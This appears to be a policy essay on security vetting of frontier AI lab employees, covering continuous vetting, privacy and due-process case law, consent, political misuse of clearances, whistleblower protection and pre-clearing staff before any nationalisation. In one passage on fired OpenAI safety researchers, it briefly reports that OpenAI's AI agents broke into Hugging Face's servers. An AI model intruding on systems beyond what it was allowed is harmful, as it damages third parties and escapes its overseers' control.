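If Leila gets the job, the lab may never ask about her loans again, but a government scheme modelled on clearances would search her records for new debts, arrests and trips abroad for as long as she worked with the weights. She might object that this invades her privacy, that she could lose her career without a fair hearing, that she agreed only because she needed the job, or that officials could use the scheme against their critics. Merchant seamen made similar objections in the 1950s, when the Coast Guard screened them for loyalty, and won in court.

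### What happens after the first check

Continuous vetting searches criminal, terrorism and financial databases as well as public records, and can do so at any time while a person remains eligible, according to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*. Foreign travel and credit problems can also set off an alert. A 2016 directive lets investigators look at people's public social media posts but not demand their passwords.

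An alert doesn't prove anything, so the agency first decides whether it is valid and worth pursuing. A court record, for example, might belong to someone else with the same name. If the alert is valid and worth pursuing, investigators gather facts, and adjudicators then uphold, suspend or revoke the person's eligibility, according to a one-page summary from DCSA. The agency can also work with the person to fix the problem, perhaps by asking for proof that they are paying off a debt.

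*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported that DHS handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took 13 days on average to review them. DHS rated 92 percent of the alerts low-risk and 2 percent, or about 10,000, high-risk.

An unresolved alert can hold someone back even if it turns out to be harmless. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor ManTech, told a federal advisory committee in September 2026 that such alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. She asked DCSA to involve company security officers in resolving them. That might shorten the wait, but an employee might not want their employer to know about an arrest or a bankruptcy.

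The government also monitors some of its own workers who have no access to classified information. The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* describes plans to extend continuous vetting to Defense Department staff without clearances, and Biometric Update reported that it was later extended to federal workers in non-sensitive jobs.

Unlike a clearance holder, a lab engineer hasn't asked the government for a job, a contract or access to secrets. If she missed a loan payment, the alert would go to an agency that had never employed her, and she would have no clearance for it to suspend. The agency could advise the lab to restrict her access or, if Congress had made approval compulsory, withdraw the approval. The government would be watching her finances and travel, which goes beyond the lab's own logs of what she did on its systems.

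### Privacy

The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), from 28 scientists, engineers and other staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. NASA owns the laboratory, but the California Institute of Technology runs it and employed them. NASA classed their jobs as low-risk. Under a 2004 presidential directive, NASA began to require contractors' staff to pass the same background check as federal employees. Anyone who refused would lose access to the laboratory and therefore their job.

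One form had questions about illegal drug use in the past year and any treatment or counselling for it. Another had open-ended questions for references and former landlords about any adverse information they had on the employee's honesty, finances, mental stability or general behaviour. The employees argued that the treatment question and the open-ended questions violated a constitutional right to keep personal information private.

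In NASA v. Nelson (2011), all eight justices who took part ruled for NASA. Justice Alito's majority opinion assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects a right to informational privacy. He found the background-check questions reasonable for an employer to ask, and noted that the Privacy Act limited what the government could do with the answers. Justices Scalia and Thomas would have held that the right doesn't exist.

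Supporters of lab vetting could reasonably argue that if the government may ask these questions about people who design space probes, it may also ask them about people who can copy model weights. But Alito relied heavily on the fact that the government was managing its own facility, whereas at a private lab it would be regulating someone else's. The employees also challenged a background check, not automated searches that continue for years.

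Supporters could fill part of that gap with *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). The Supreme Court upheld federal rules that made private railways test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, even if nobody suspected a particular worker. It reasoned that a crew member's mistake could kill people before anyone noticed a problem, and that railway staff already worked under close safety regulation. But the danger from stolen model weights is harder to demonstrate than the danger from a drunk train driver, and lab staff have no comparable history of regulation, so they could argue that they have more reason to expect privacy.

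The government would also have to show that searching private records helps. In the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder, the evidence reported so far came mainly from his workplace. OpenAI found the device and said it used its own AI models to identify who had put it there, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. The FBI also alleges that he spent about a month using an AI assistant to look up information about meeting-room calendars. A lab could look for such behaviour without anyone reading employees' bank statements. But if he had received unexplained payments, his bank records might have raised suspicion earlier.

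Government files are a risk to the people in them. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. Officials suspected China. A union argued that failing to protect the records violated its members' constitutional rights. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that claim in 2019 but allowed other claims under the Privacy Act to proceed. A Defense Department notice describes a single records system for questionnaires, investigations, adjudications and continuous vetting, which is convenient for adjudicators but would also make it easier for a thief to take all of these records at once.

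The Privacy Act doesn't cover foreign staff such as Leila, so they have less protection. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that NSPM-11 refers only to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". EPIC was writing about the government's use of AI, but the omission would also matter if agencies vetted lab staff under the memorandum.

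The best answer to the privacy objection is to collect less information. An agency could look only for signs of foreign control, such as undisclosed payments from a foreign government, and only among people who can copy or release a model's weights. Searching every employee's credit history would be much harder to justify.

### A fair hearing

Congress passed the Magnuson Act in August 1950, soon after the Korean War began, to protect ships and ports from sabotage. President Truman used it to have the Coast Guard screen merchant seamen, most of whom worked for private shipping companies and handled no secrets. Officials could bar a sailor as a security risk without telling him the exact accusation or who had made it.

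In *Parker v. Lester* (1955), the federal appeals court for the western states held that this violated the sailors' right to due process. The government argued that it needed to protect its informants, but the court decided that a system of "secret informers, whisperers and tale-bearers" wasn't important enough to justify denying people even basic procedural protections. It also thought that a private worker's freedom to follow an occupation deserved more constitutional protection than a government employee's claim to keep their job.

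The Coast Guard changed its procedures but continued the screening. Herbert Schneider, a marine engineer, admitted he had once belonged to the Communist Party but refused to answer further questions about his views and associations. In *Schneider v. Smith* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for him without deciding whether such screening could ever be constitutional. It held that the Magnuson Act, which let the President guard against sabotage and similar acts, did not clearly authorise officials to examine people's beliefs, reading habits or political associations. A vague law on AI security might therefore be a weak basis for questions about an engineer's politics.

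People who do handle secrets have also won hearings. William Greene was an engineer and general manager at a company that made military equipment. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his clearance over alleged communist associations. His company let him go, and he became an architectural draftsman, with his pay falling from $18,000 a year to $4,400. Officials relied on statements from people he never got to question.

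The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) because neither Congress nor the President had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to take away a person's livelihood this way. The Court did not decide whether they could. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that gave contractors' employees the right to a hearing, which they still have.

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) made it much harder to challenge the decision itself. Thomas Egan lost his labouring job at a submarine base when the Navy denied him a clearance, partly because of his criminal record. The Supreme Court held that the federal board that reviews dismissals couldn't examine whether the Navy's security judgment was right, because predicting who might betray secrets is a job for the executive branch and takes expertise the board lacked. The Court allowed an exception if Congress specifically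 provides for review.

A court might not defer as much as the justices did in *Egan* if an agency kept an engineer away from unclassified weights. The justices relied on the President's power to control national security information and to decide who is trustworthy enough for executive branch jobs that involve it. A private engineer has no such job, and the weights don't belong to the government. In most respects the engineer is more like the sailors in *Parker* than like Egan.

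Some courts have read *Egan* broadly, though. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), a federal appeals court applied it to an accounting technician and a commissary worker whose jobs the Defense Department considered sensitive, although neither needed classified access. Both were federal employees, so the case doesn't settle what would happen at a lab. But a government lawyer could argue that predicting whether someone will steal weights is just as hard as predicting whether someone will leak secrets.

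The National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* describes another extension. Nathan Mowery sued for religious discrimination after the CIA stopped processing him for a post following a psychological evaluation. Although the agency said it hadn't formally denied him a clearance, the court dismissed his case in 2022 because the evaluation had judged whether he could protect classified information. The court's focus on the substance of the decision rather than its label might help a lab engineer, since a decision about private weights wouldn't be a judgment about classified information even if the government called it a "clearance."

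Courts have also required a fair process in national security cases outside the clearance system. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) arose after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond, although the court wouldn't second-guess the President's judgment about the danger. A lab engineer barred by law from working with model weights could probably get at least the same chance to respond, but might still struggle to persuade a judge that the agency was wrong about them.

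If the agency only advises the lab, the engineer's constitutional claim is weaker. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police circulated a flyer that named a man as a shoplifter, and the Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not violate his right to due process. An engineer who lost a job after bad advice would have suffered more than damage to reputation, but the agency could reply that the lab made the decision.

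Officials have a good reason to withhold evidence that could expose an informant, but they could give the engineer an unclassified summary of it, as the port programme does. Some summaries would be too vague for the engineer to answer, and in those cases the judge who read the full evidence would have to be especially sceptical of it.

### Consent when the job is at stake

NSPM-11 offers help to "willing" companies, so the lab decides whether to take part and its employees face the consequences. An engineer who refuses to sign the consent form may lose access to the models and then their job. Someone on an H-1B work visa who loses their job generally has at most 60 days to find a new employer, change status or leave the country.

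An officially voluntary scheme can also become hard for a company to refuse. In August 2026 the administration told AI companies that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of their models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules", as Fortune (2026) reported. The executive order behind the framework says it isn't mandatory, and neither critic was discussing staff checks. But a lab that wanted a quick review of its next model might think it unwise to decline the government's help with vetting staff.

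The railway case helps employees in one respect. Some of the drug-testing rules in *Skinner* allowed railways to test their workers but didn't require it. The Supreme Court still treated those tests as government action, because the government had removed legal barriers to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests and asked to share the results. If an agency strongly encouraged labs to vet people and received their data, employees could argue that the Constitution applied even though their lab had joined by choice.

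The reply to the consent objection is that every employer sets conditions. Engineers who want to handle model weights already accept private background checks and monitoring at work. They are usually well paid and can find another job more easily than a dockworker can. This reply is persuasive if the scheme covers a few jobs and the lab offers other work to people who decline vetting, but less so if all five or so frontier labs join, because refusing would then shut someone out of much of the field.

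Congress could deal with this more honestly by making the checks compulsory for a short list of jobs and giving workers enforceable rights. Workers might be better off under that law than under a voluntary scheme they couldn't realistically refuse and had no right to challenge.

### Political misuse

Chris Krebs ran CISA during the 2020 election, which he called the most secure in American history, and President Trump fired him. On 9 April 2025 Trump signed the White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, a memorandum accusing officials of pressing social media companies to silence conservatives. It ordered an investigation of Krebs's time in government and told agencies to revoke his clearance "consistent with existing law" (quoted by the Benton Institute under the same title).

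The memorandum also affected Krebs's colleagues at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, where he was by then an executive. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* (2025), Trump suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, until officials had reviewed whether those clearances served the national interest. The digital rights group EFF cited the memorandum as an example of the President using his powers against perceived enemies.

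SentinelOne said that fewer than 10 of its employees held clearances and that it would cooperate, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*. The Record's *Chris Krebs leaves SentinelOne after Trump memo, saying ‘this is my fight’* reported that Krebs soon resigned, telling colleagues that "this is my fight, not the company's". DHS later told CBS News that he was under active investigation and had therefore lost his Global Entry membership, which speeds travellers through border checks. There appears to be no public account of how the review of his colleagues ended.

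If several hundred engineers at a frontier lab needed government approval to work, an executive who had angered officials might feel even more pressure to resign.

In 2025 Trump also issued orders against law firms that had employed or represented people he regarded as opponents. He told agencies to suspend the security clearances of the firms' lawyers, end federal contracts and keep the firms' staff out of federal buildings. Four firms sued (Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, Susman Godfrey and WilmerHale), and four trial judges in Washington ruled for them. The threat still worked on other firms, which settled in advance by promising free legal work worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Associated Press's *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026).

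The government appealed. In March 2026 it told the court it was dropping the cases (Polantz, 2026, *Trump administration drops suits against law firms with ties to Democrats*), then changed its mind. At the hearing on 14 May, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what would happen if a Democratic president revoked the clearances of every lawyer who represented a Republican. The government's lawyer agreed that no court could review it, and suggested impeachment, elections or a new law as remedies (Law & Crime, *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*). He took the same position on a revocation based on race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*).

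The appeals court had apparently not ruled by 19 November 2026. The firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, said that day that the case could go to the Supreme Court, particularly if the appeals judges disagreed with one another (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

The same judges are considering the case of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Trump revoked his security clearance in March 2025, and a trial judge ordered the government to restore it that December. Zaid's lawyer told the appeals court that his client had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*.

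Zaid now represents Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who has often criticised Trump. In August 2026 the Pentagon announced on social media that it had revoked Kendall's clearance for disclosing classified information about Air Force One. Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026) reports that Kendall denies the accusation and plans to sue.

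People on the other side of politics have similar complaints. Kelli-Ann Reilly, a financial analyst, had worked at the FBI for 26 years when she told her supervisor that the 2020 election involved irregularities and that courts might overturn it. By her account, the FBI suspended her clearance within a month. It said she had repeated baseless conspiracy theories and might be vulnerable to manipulation. In June 2026 a federal judge in Florida called her allegations "profoundly troubling" but held that *Egan* and a later appeals court decision left him no power to hear them, according to Reason's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026).

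These rulings create a bad incentive. Trump acted openly against Zaid and the law firms, and they won at trial, while Reilly lost because the FBI had used its ordinary clearance process. An official who wanted to punish a lab's critic would be less likely to face a judge if they quietly opened an investigation than if they announced the punishment in an order.

The best defence of government vetting is that these are unusual cases. Most of the people named were lawyers, politicians or former senior officials, while adjudicators decide huge numbers of routine cases under published guidelines. The government can also punish a lab without vetting its staff. It excluded Anthropic's models from the Pentagon's supply chain, and Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government was justified in citing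 national security. But vetting would add a way to target individual employees, including people too junior to attract reporters or a well-known lawyer.

### Lab staff who speak out

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety team, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". No government vetting is known to have played a part in the decision.

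Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had investigated how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, in July. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

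The three safety researchers OpenAI fired said that their dismissals would discourage others from raising concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denied firing them for speaking out and said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the company's statement, which gives no details of the breach, so outsiders can't tell from this who is right.

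If the three had needed government approval to work with unreleased models, OpenAI's findings could have led an agency to investigate them, because the federal guidelines treat mishandling an employer's proprietary information as a security concern even if it isn't classified. If other labs required the same approval, the three might have been unable to start a new job at one until the agency had finished, much like the contractors' staff whose alerts remain unresolved. Their former colleagues would know this when deciding whether to answer a question from METR.

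Criticising the government could be risky too. A researcher who publicly opposed the Pentagon's use of a model might wonder whether an official would reopen their file. Officials wouldn't have to do this often to make people cautious, since outsiders couldn't tell whether a particular alert was genuine.

However, government vetting might sometimes protect a critic. OpenAI investigated its own employees and decided the case itself, whereas an independent adjudicator would have to hear both sides. A decision in the employee's favour could also help them find another job. Exempting safety researchers from vetting would be unsafe, because they often work with unreleased models and a spy could claim to be a whistleblower.

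Existing whistleblower protections would leave gaps. Under 50 USC 3341, officials may not revoke a clearance in retaliation for certain lawful disclosures, such as reports to an inspector general or Congress. A California law from 2025 protects some frontier lab staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people within the company. An employee who spoke to an outside evaluator such as METR could easily fall outside both laws. A vetting law should therefore list the outside evaluators whom staff may talk to and the information they may share, so that an ordinary safety conversation isn't treated as evidence of disloyalty.

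### Safeguards

Congress could reduce these dangers by writing several protections into the law:

- The agency could search only listed records, for listed purposes. It could not consider lawful speech, political views, union activity or protected reports about safety. Officials who handle immigration, export control or government purchasing could not use the files, except as evidence of espionage or another serious crime, and the agency would delete them a fixed time after the person left the job.
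- Employees would learn before they agreed which records the agency would search and how long the searches would last. If the agency decided against someone, it would have to give unclassified reasons within a set time. It could delay this to protect an active spy investigation, but only with a judge's permission.
- An employee could appeal to someone outside the agency and then to a court. Congress would have to state clearly that judges may review the decision itself, because otherwise the government would rely on *Egan*. The lab would keep paying the employee during the appeal and could move them to less sensitive work.
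- An outside auditor would examine individual files and publish the number of refusals, reversals and long delays, with results by nationality. The auditor would also compare the dates of investigations with the dates of complaints and public criticism. If the agency tended to open files soon after people spoke out, the auditor should be able to see it.
- The agency's power to vet lab staff would end after, say, four years unless Congress renewed it. Appeals would continue after that date, so that nobody would be stuck with an adverse finding from a scheme that no longer existed.

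These protections would have drawbacks. Narrow searches would miss some warning signs, and a real spy could use an appeal to find out what the government knew. Publishing results by nationality could also identify individuals if a lab had only two employees from a particular country, so the auditor might have to combine small groups.

An agency could adopt most of these safeguards in its own rules without waiting for Congress, and courts might enforce them. In July 2026 a federal appeals court held that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to follow their own written procedures before dismissing staff assigned to diversity programmes, even when the order came from the top. The officers had a right to seek reassignment and to appeal, though not to keep their jobs, according to Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*. But an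 agency can rewrite its rules, so only a statute could protect lab staff from an administration that wanted to remove the safeguards.

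## Should lab staff be cleared now in case their work is later classified or nationalised?

A vetting law with those safeguards would suit labs whose weights remain private property, but some forecasters expect the government to classify the most capable models within a few years, or to take over their development. Researchers without clearances could then lose access to their own project while they waited for one, and a Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average in 2026. The government could avoid this by starting to clear them now.

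### Who expects a takeover?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some form of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He thinks this could happen without literal nationalisation. The Defense Department might work with the labs as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the labs might "voluntarily" merge into a national effort. He expects a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and accept "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

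Aschenbrenner argues that if the project is coming anyway, the government should start a couple of years early, so that it has time to improve security, prepare officials and merge the labs before someone steals the weights. He doesn't ask for clearances in advance, but vetting a few hundred people would be one of the slower jobs, so anyone who accepts his forecast has a reason to begin it early.

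*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes a rush to clear staff at a fictional lab called OpenBrain. In late 2026, the Defense Department gives the lab more work, but its purchasing bureaucracy slows progress. China then steals the weights of OpenBrain's model, officials want more control, and the company signs a contract with the government to stay on good terms with the president, according to the scenario's summary. Everyone who works on the models has two months to get a clearance. Most employees get one because officials rush the cases, but the lab sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety.

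Two months is far shorter than the average wait for an ordinary contractor, but it may be achievable, because an agency could put a few hundred researchers at the front of the queue and give them extra investigators. Lab staff would therefore probably be kept off the project for less time than that average if the project mattered to the President.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned in its 2025 report *Building AI Surge Capacity* that the government might need outside experts within days if someone stole a frontier model or used one in a cyberattack. Even the faster ways of hiring them routinely take three to six months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material can take more than a year. LawAI recommends that agencies recruit and clear experts beforehand and let them keep their normal jobs until a crisis, an arrangement it calls "zero-hour" status. The report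 is about lending experts to the government, which would involve far fewer people than clearing every researcher at a lab in case the government took it over.

Clearing the staff would also solve only part of the problem. The lab itself would need a facility clearance, which OpenAI has said can take a year or longer, and government approval of how it stores secrets. If officials classified a model's weights overnight, even a fully cleared team couldn't lawfully work on them on the lab's ordinary network. Officials who wanted the research to continue would have to allow some kind of transition for the buildings and computers, and they could include the staff in it.

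### How could private AI work become classified?

The simplest way for a lab's work to become classified is for the government to pay for it, because officials can classify weights that a lab produces for an agency. They could also classify an existing model if the government bought its weights. A contract with one lab would not let officials classify the same training method if a rival discovered it with its own money.

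A lab might refuse to sell. The Defense Production Act, whose main powers Congress must periodically renew, lets the President make companies give priority to certain government orders. Priority on orders does not give the government ownership of the company or everything it has already made. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), as of 21 May 2026 the government had not used the act for a project like the one Aschenbrenner described. Seizing a lab would be harder still. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

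The Atomic Energy Act is a second route to classification, and it doesn't require government ownership. Its "Restricted Data" category covers information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is classified from its creation, so if a commercial model wrote out a workable nuclear bomb design, the design could be Restricted Data before any official had read it.

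It is much less clear whether the weights would be Restricted Data too. A prosecutor could argue that a file from which anyone can extract a bomb design contains the design. The lab could reply that the weights are mostly about other things and that the model might have derived the design from public physics. In 1979 the government used the act to persuade a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that the writer had put together without access to secrets. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether this use of the law was constitutional.

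Even on the broadest reading, Restricted Data would not cover a model whose only dangerous capabilities were in hacking or biology, or a training method unrelated to nuclear physics.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret, even one the government doesn't own, if a defence agency believes that publishing it would harm national security. In peacetime, an order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Someone who deliberately breaks an order can go to prison for up to two years. Applicants can claim compensation for losses the order causes.

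A lab can mostly avoid such orders by not applying for patents. Labs often keep their training methods as trade secrets, and they don't need a patent to use their model weights. An order also restricts who may learn about the invention without making it ordinary classified information, so it would not by itself require the inventors to get clearances before continuing their work.

Congress could go much further by passing a statute that creates a category for dangerous AI similar to Restricted Data, as Arnold proposes, and applying it to every frontier lab, including those that sell nothing to the government. Researchers might use the First Amendment to challenge limits on publishing their own work, and a company could demand payment under the Fifth Amendment if the government took its property.

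A statute could also deal with the lock-out directly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let people who already had access under the Manhattan Project keep it while the FBI investigated them. The army had already checked many of them, so the risk was lower than it would be at a lab that had done no serious screening. But the precedent weakens the case for clearing everyone now, because the law that classified the work could also give existing staff a few months to go through vetting.

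### Does a possible takeover count as a foreseeable need?

Under Executive Order 12968, as printed in the Federal Register, an agency may request or grant eligibility for access to classified information only where there is "a demonstrated, foreseeable need for access", unless the agency requires all its employees to be eligible. The order also requires agencies to keep the number of eligible people to the minimum needed for their work.

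Supporters of early clearing can point to the word "foreseeable", which lets an agency clear people before they need to see secret documents. If a classified project starts in March, the agency can clear the engineers the previous autumn. LawAI similarly argues that clearing its crisis experts is prudent because they will plausibly need secret information, even if a particular crisis turns out not to involve any.

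The government's plans give this argument some support. In section 4(b) of memorandum NSPM-11, the White House told officials to draw up a roadmap for advanced computing that should include AI facilities with "high security requirements". Those facilities will need staff, and frontier labs employ many of the people with the skills to work in them.

However, the need must also be "demonstrated" for a particular person. A forecast that Washington will probably take control of AI by 2028 doesn't show which engineers it would keep, what secrets they would see or what level of clearance they would need. If a forecast were enough, an agency could clear the staff of any drug company that might help in a future pandemic.

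The forecasts are also uncertain. Dubach found that many of Aschenbrenner's technical predictions had done well, but most of his political ones had not come true: the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and export controls had loosened. Some of Aschenbrenner's predictions run to 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to call those wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their scenario as one of many possible futures and say that events after 2026 are much harder to predict. The government has become more involved since Dubach wrote, through export controls on AI models and the new Super Intelligence Force, but neither is a plan to take over a lab.

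The contractor rule on eCFR is also a reason not to clear lab staff now. It bars companies from requesting clearances "to establish a cache of cleared employees", and a few hundred researchers cleared for a project that doesn't exist would be such a cache.

Officials who knowingly and wilfully grant eligibility in breach of the executive order can face dismissal or suspension without pay. An engineer couldn't use the order to insist on early vetting, because an official's decision that someone no longer needs access is final.

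A concrete plan would justify clearing some staff now. Suppose the Energy Department signed a contract for a lab to help run a secure computing site in an emergency. The contract might name 40 jobs, describe the secrets each would involve and require a classified exercise every six months. The department could then show a need to clear the people in those 40 jobs, even if the emergency never came. It couldn't clear the lab's other researchers on the same grounds.

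Vetting could sometimes begin before a lab signed a classified contract. *Contingent Offers on an Unawarded Contract*, a post on the ClearedJobs.Net blog, notes that the contractor rule allows sponsorship for clearance during bidding as well as afterwards. It also explains why this doesn't let companies build up a reserve of cleared staff. An agency planning a secret AI project could invite labs to bid, then clear the few people at each lab who had to read the classified requirements.

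The President could also change the "foreseeable need" rule, since it comes from an executive order. Congress told the President to write access procedures but did not write that test itself. A new order could create a standby status for people whom an agency had investigated but who had no present need to see secrets. Changing the rule openly would be more honest than stretching its present wording to cover anyone who might one day be useful.

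### What could the government do instead?

The government could investigate lab staff now and decide on their eligibility later. The executive order limits when agencies may request or grant eligibility, but it doesn't plainly forbid them to collect facts for another lawful purpose. Agencies might do so as part of the help with vetting that NSPM-11 offers labs, though they would still need legal authority and the employees' consent. Adjudication took up about half of the average wait for a Top Secret clearance in 2026, so completing the investigation in advance could cut the wait by roughly half.

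Investigating lab staff now, in case they later need clearances, would fit well with the advisory check that some people already want for access to model weights. The agency would learn something useful immediately, and it could reuse its findings in a crisis if it had investigated deeply enough for a clearance. But officials might come to treat the file as if it were a clearance. Employees should therefore know before they agree whether the agency may use their answers for a later clearance.

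Agencies can grant a temporary, or interim, clearance more quickly if nothing adverse has turned up. The government routinely considers a contractor's applicants for one when it opens the full investigation, according to DCSA's *Interim Clearances*. Interim clearances can save several months, experts told LawAI, although some agencies restrict holders so heavily that they can't do much useful work. An interim Secret clearance doesn't allow access to Restricted Data, which would matter if officials had classified a model because of its nuclear knowledge.

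If the government withdraws an interim clearance, the employee can't appeal. That is a serious weakness if their whole career depends on the newly classified project.

An interim clearance is also least reassuring after foreign spying is discovered at a lab, which Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* suggest might lead to a government takeover. A competent spy would have a clean record and could easily pass the initial review. The government would be admitting people quickly when it had most reason to suspect that one of them was a spy.

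Temporary access can also outlast its purpose. In January 2025 Trump authorised interim Top Secret access for White House staff for up to six months. His aide Natalie Harp may have been among them. Homeland Security News Wire, citing an MS Now report, says she worked there for more than a year without completing the normal clearance process and several times declined to begin it. She later received a clearance. The episode shows that a president can give uncleared people access to secrets almost immediately, which makes it less likely that staff at a nationalised lab would be locked out for long. It also suggests that officials may not insist on the investigation once someone important is already at work.

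An agency can grant someone one-time access limited to a single classified project, with an end date, but this doesn't shorten the wait because the person must first pass the same investigation as anyone else. Under a separate rule, an agency can give someone who already has a lower clearance specific information at a higher level for up to 180 days to meet an unexpected need. A researcher with a Secret clearance could use this rule to join a Top Secret project while the deeper investigation went ahead.

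In an emergency, President Obama's 2009 order on classified information lets an agency head share secrets with people who aren't otherwise eligible, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must share as little as possible, with as few people as possible. An official could use this power to ask an uncleared engineer how to shut down a dangerous model, but it would be a poor basis for employing 300 researchers on a secret project for two years.

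### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

The most promising way to clear some people early is the reserve of outside experts that Trump ordered in section 5(b) of NSPM-11. He gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to "initiate efforts to establish" it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes its members as "top non-governmental experts".

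The order doesn't mention clearances, pay, how many people would join or how often they would serve. The office could have met the deadline by starting to plan, and it is unclear how far it had got by December 2026. Crowell & Moring pointed out in June that the government had not explained on what terms it might use private staff and company knowledge, and asked whether taking part would in practice become expected.

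LawAI's 2025 design for a reserve corps could be a fuller version. Members would become part-time government employees for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. They would pass vetting beforehand and train together regularly. Because they would have defined duties, an agency could show why each member was likely to need access to secrets. Agencies can also process their own consultants for clearances outside the contractor programme, so a consultant's regular employer wouldn't need a facility clearance for this.

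The government's conflict-of-interest rules could deter lab researchers from serving, because many hold shares or stock options in their employers and might have to sell them or stay out of decisions that affect the company. Few would want to give up valuable equity for a month of service. Their employers might also refuse to release them, since a lab would probably need its best security engineer in any crisis serious enough for the government to call that engineer up.

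The reserve wouldn't guarantee that a nationalised lab could keep operating. But if 20 of the lab's 300 core researchers were members, they could start work quickly, explain the research to officials and help decide which colleagues the government should vet first. This seems a reasonable amount of preparation for a takeover that may never happen.

### Could early clearing do harm?

Some people object that preparing for nationalisation makes it more likely. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his forecast is "performative" because describing AI as a contest for national security helps to create the dangerous world he predicts. Clearing staff in advance could have a similar effect, since officials would have a list of people ready to move into a secret project, and the employees who most disliked the idea might already have left.

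*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* notes that modern armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments buy these from private companies. It argues that governments don't take over these industries because large-scale nationalisation is expensive and isn't needed to keep secrets or a technical lead. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a power station, can be copied onto a few storage drives. The argument also doesn't rule out the Boeing-style arrangement that Aschenbrenner considers likely, in which the government would remain a customer but would classify the work, and staff would still need clearances.

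Early clearing might make a takeover less likely. If Congress would act because of spies at the labs, better vetting could remove part of the reason. There is little evidence that early clearing would make a takeover either more or less likely. Clearing 40 people with named emergency roles probably wouldn't change a president's mind, but clearing thousands of employees and moving them to secure sites would already be a large step towards a government project.

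A more certain drawback is that early clearance would divide staff by citizenship. An agency can ordinarily clear only citizens. Foreigners can get limited access, but not to Top Secret information, intelligence or Restricted Data, and they can't get interim clearances. If 120 of a lab's 300 core researchers were foreign, early clearance could help at most the other 180. Managers who expected a takeover might start giving the best projects to people with clearances, years before the law required it. That would give the foreign researchers a reason to leave, and the lab could face discrimination claims.

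This would also conflict with Aschenbrenner's plan to include allies in the project. He mentions Google DeepMind in Britain, as well as Japan and South Korea. The government would need agreements to recognise allied clearances, or a new kind of access for researchers from those countries. Clearing American citizens early doesn't help with either, and negotiators could start on them without classifying anything.

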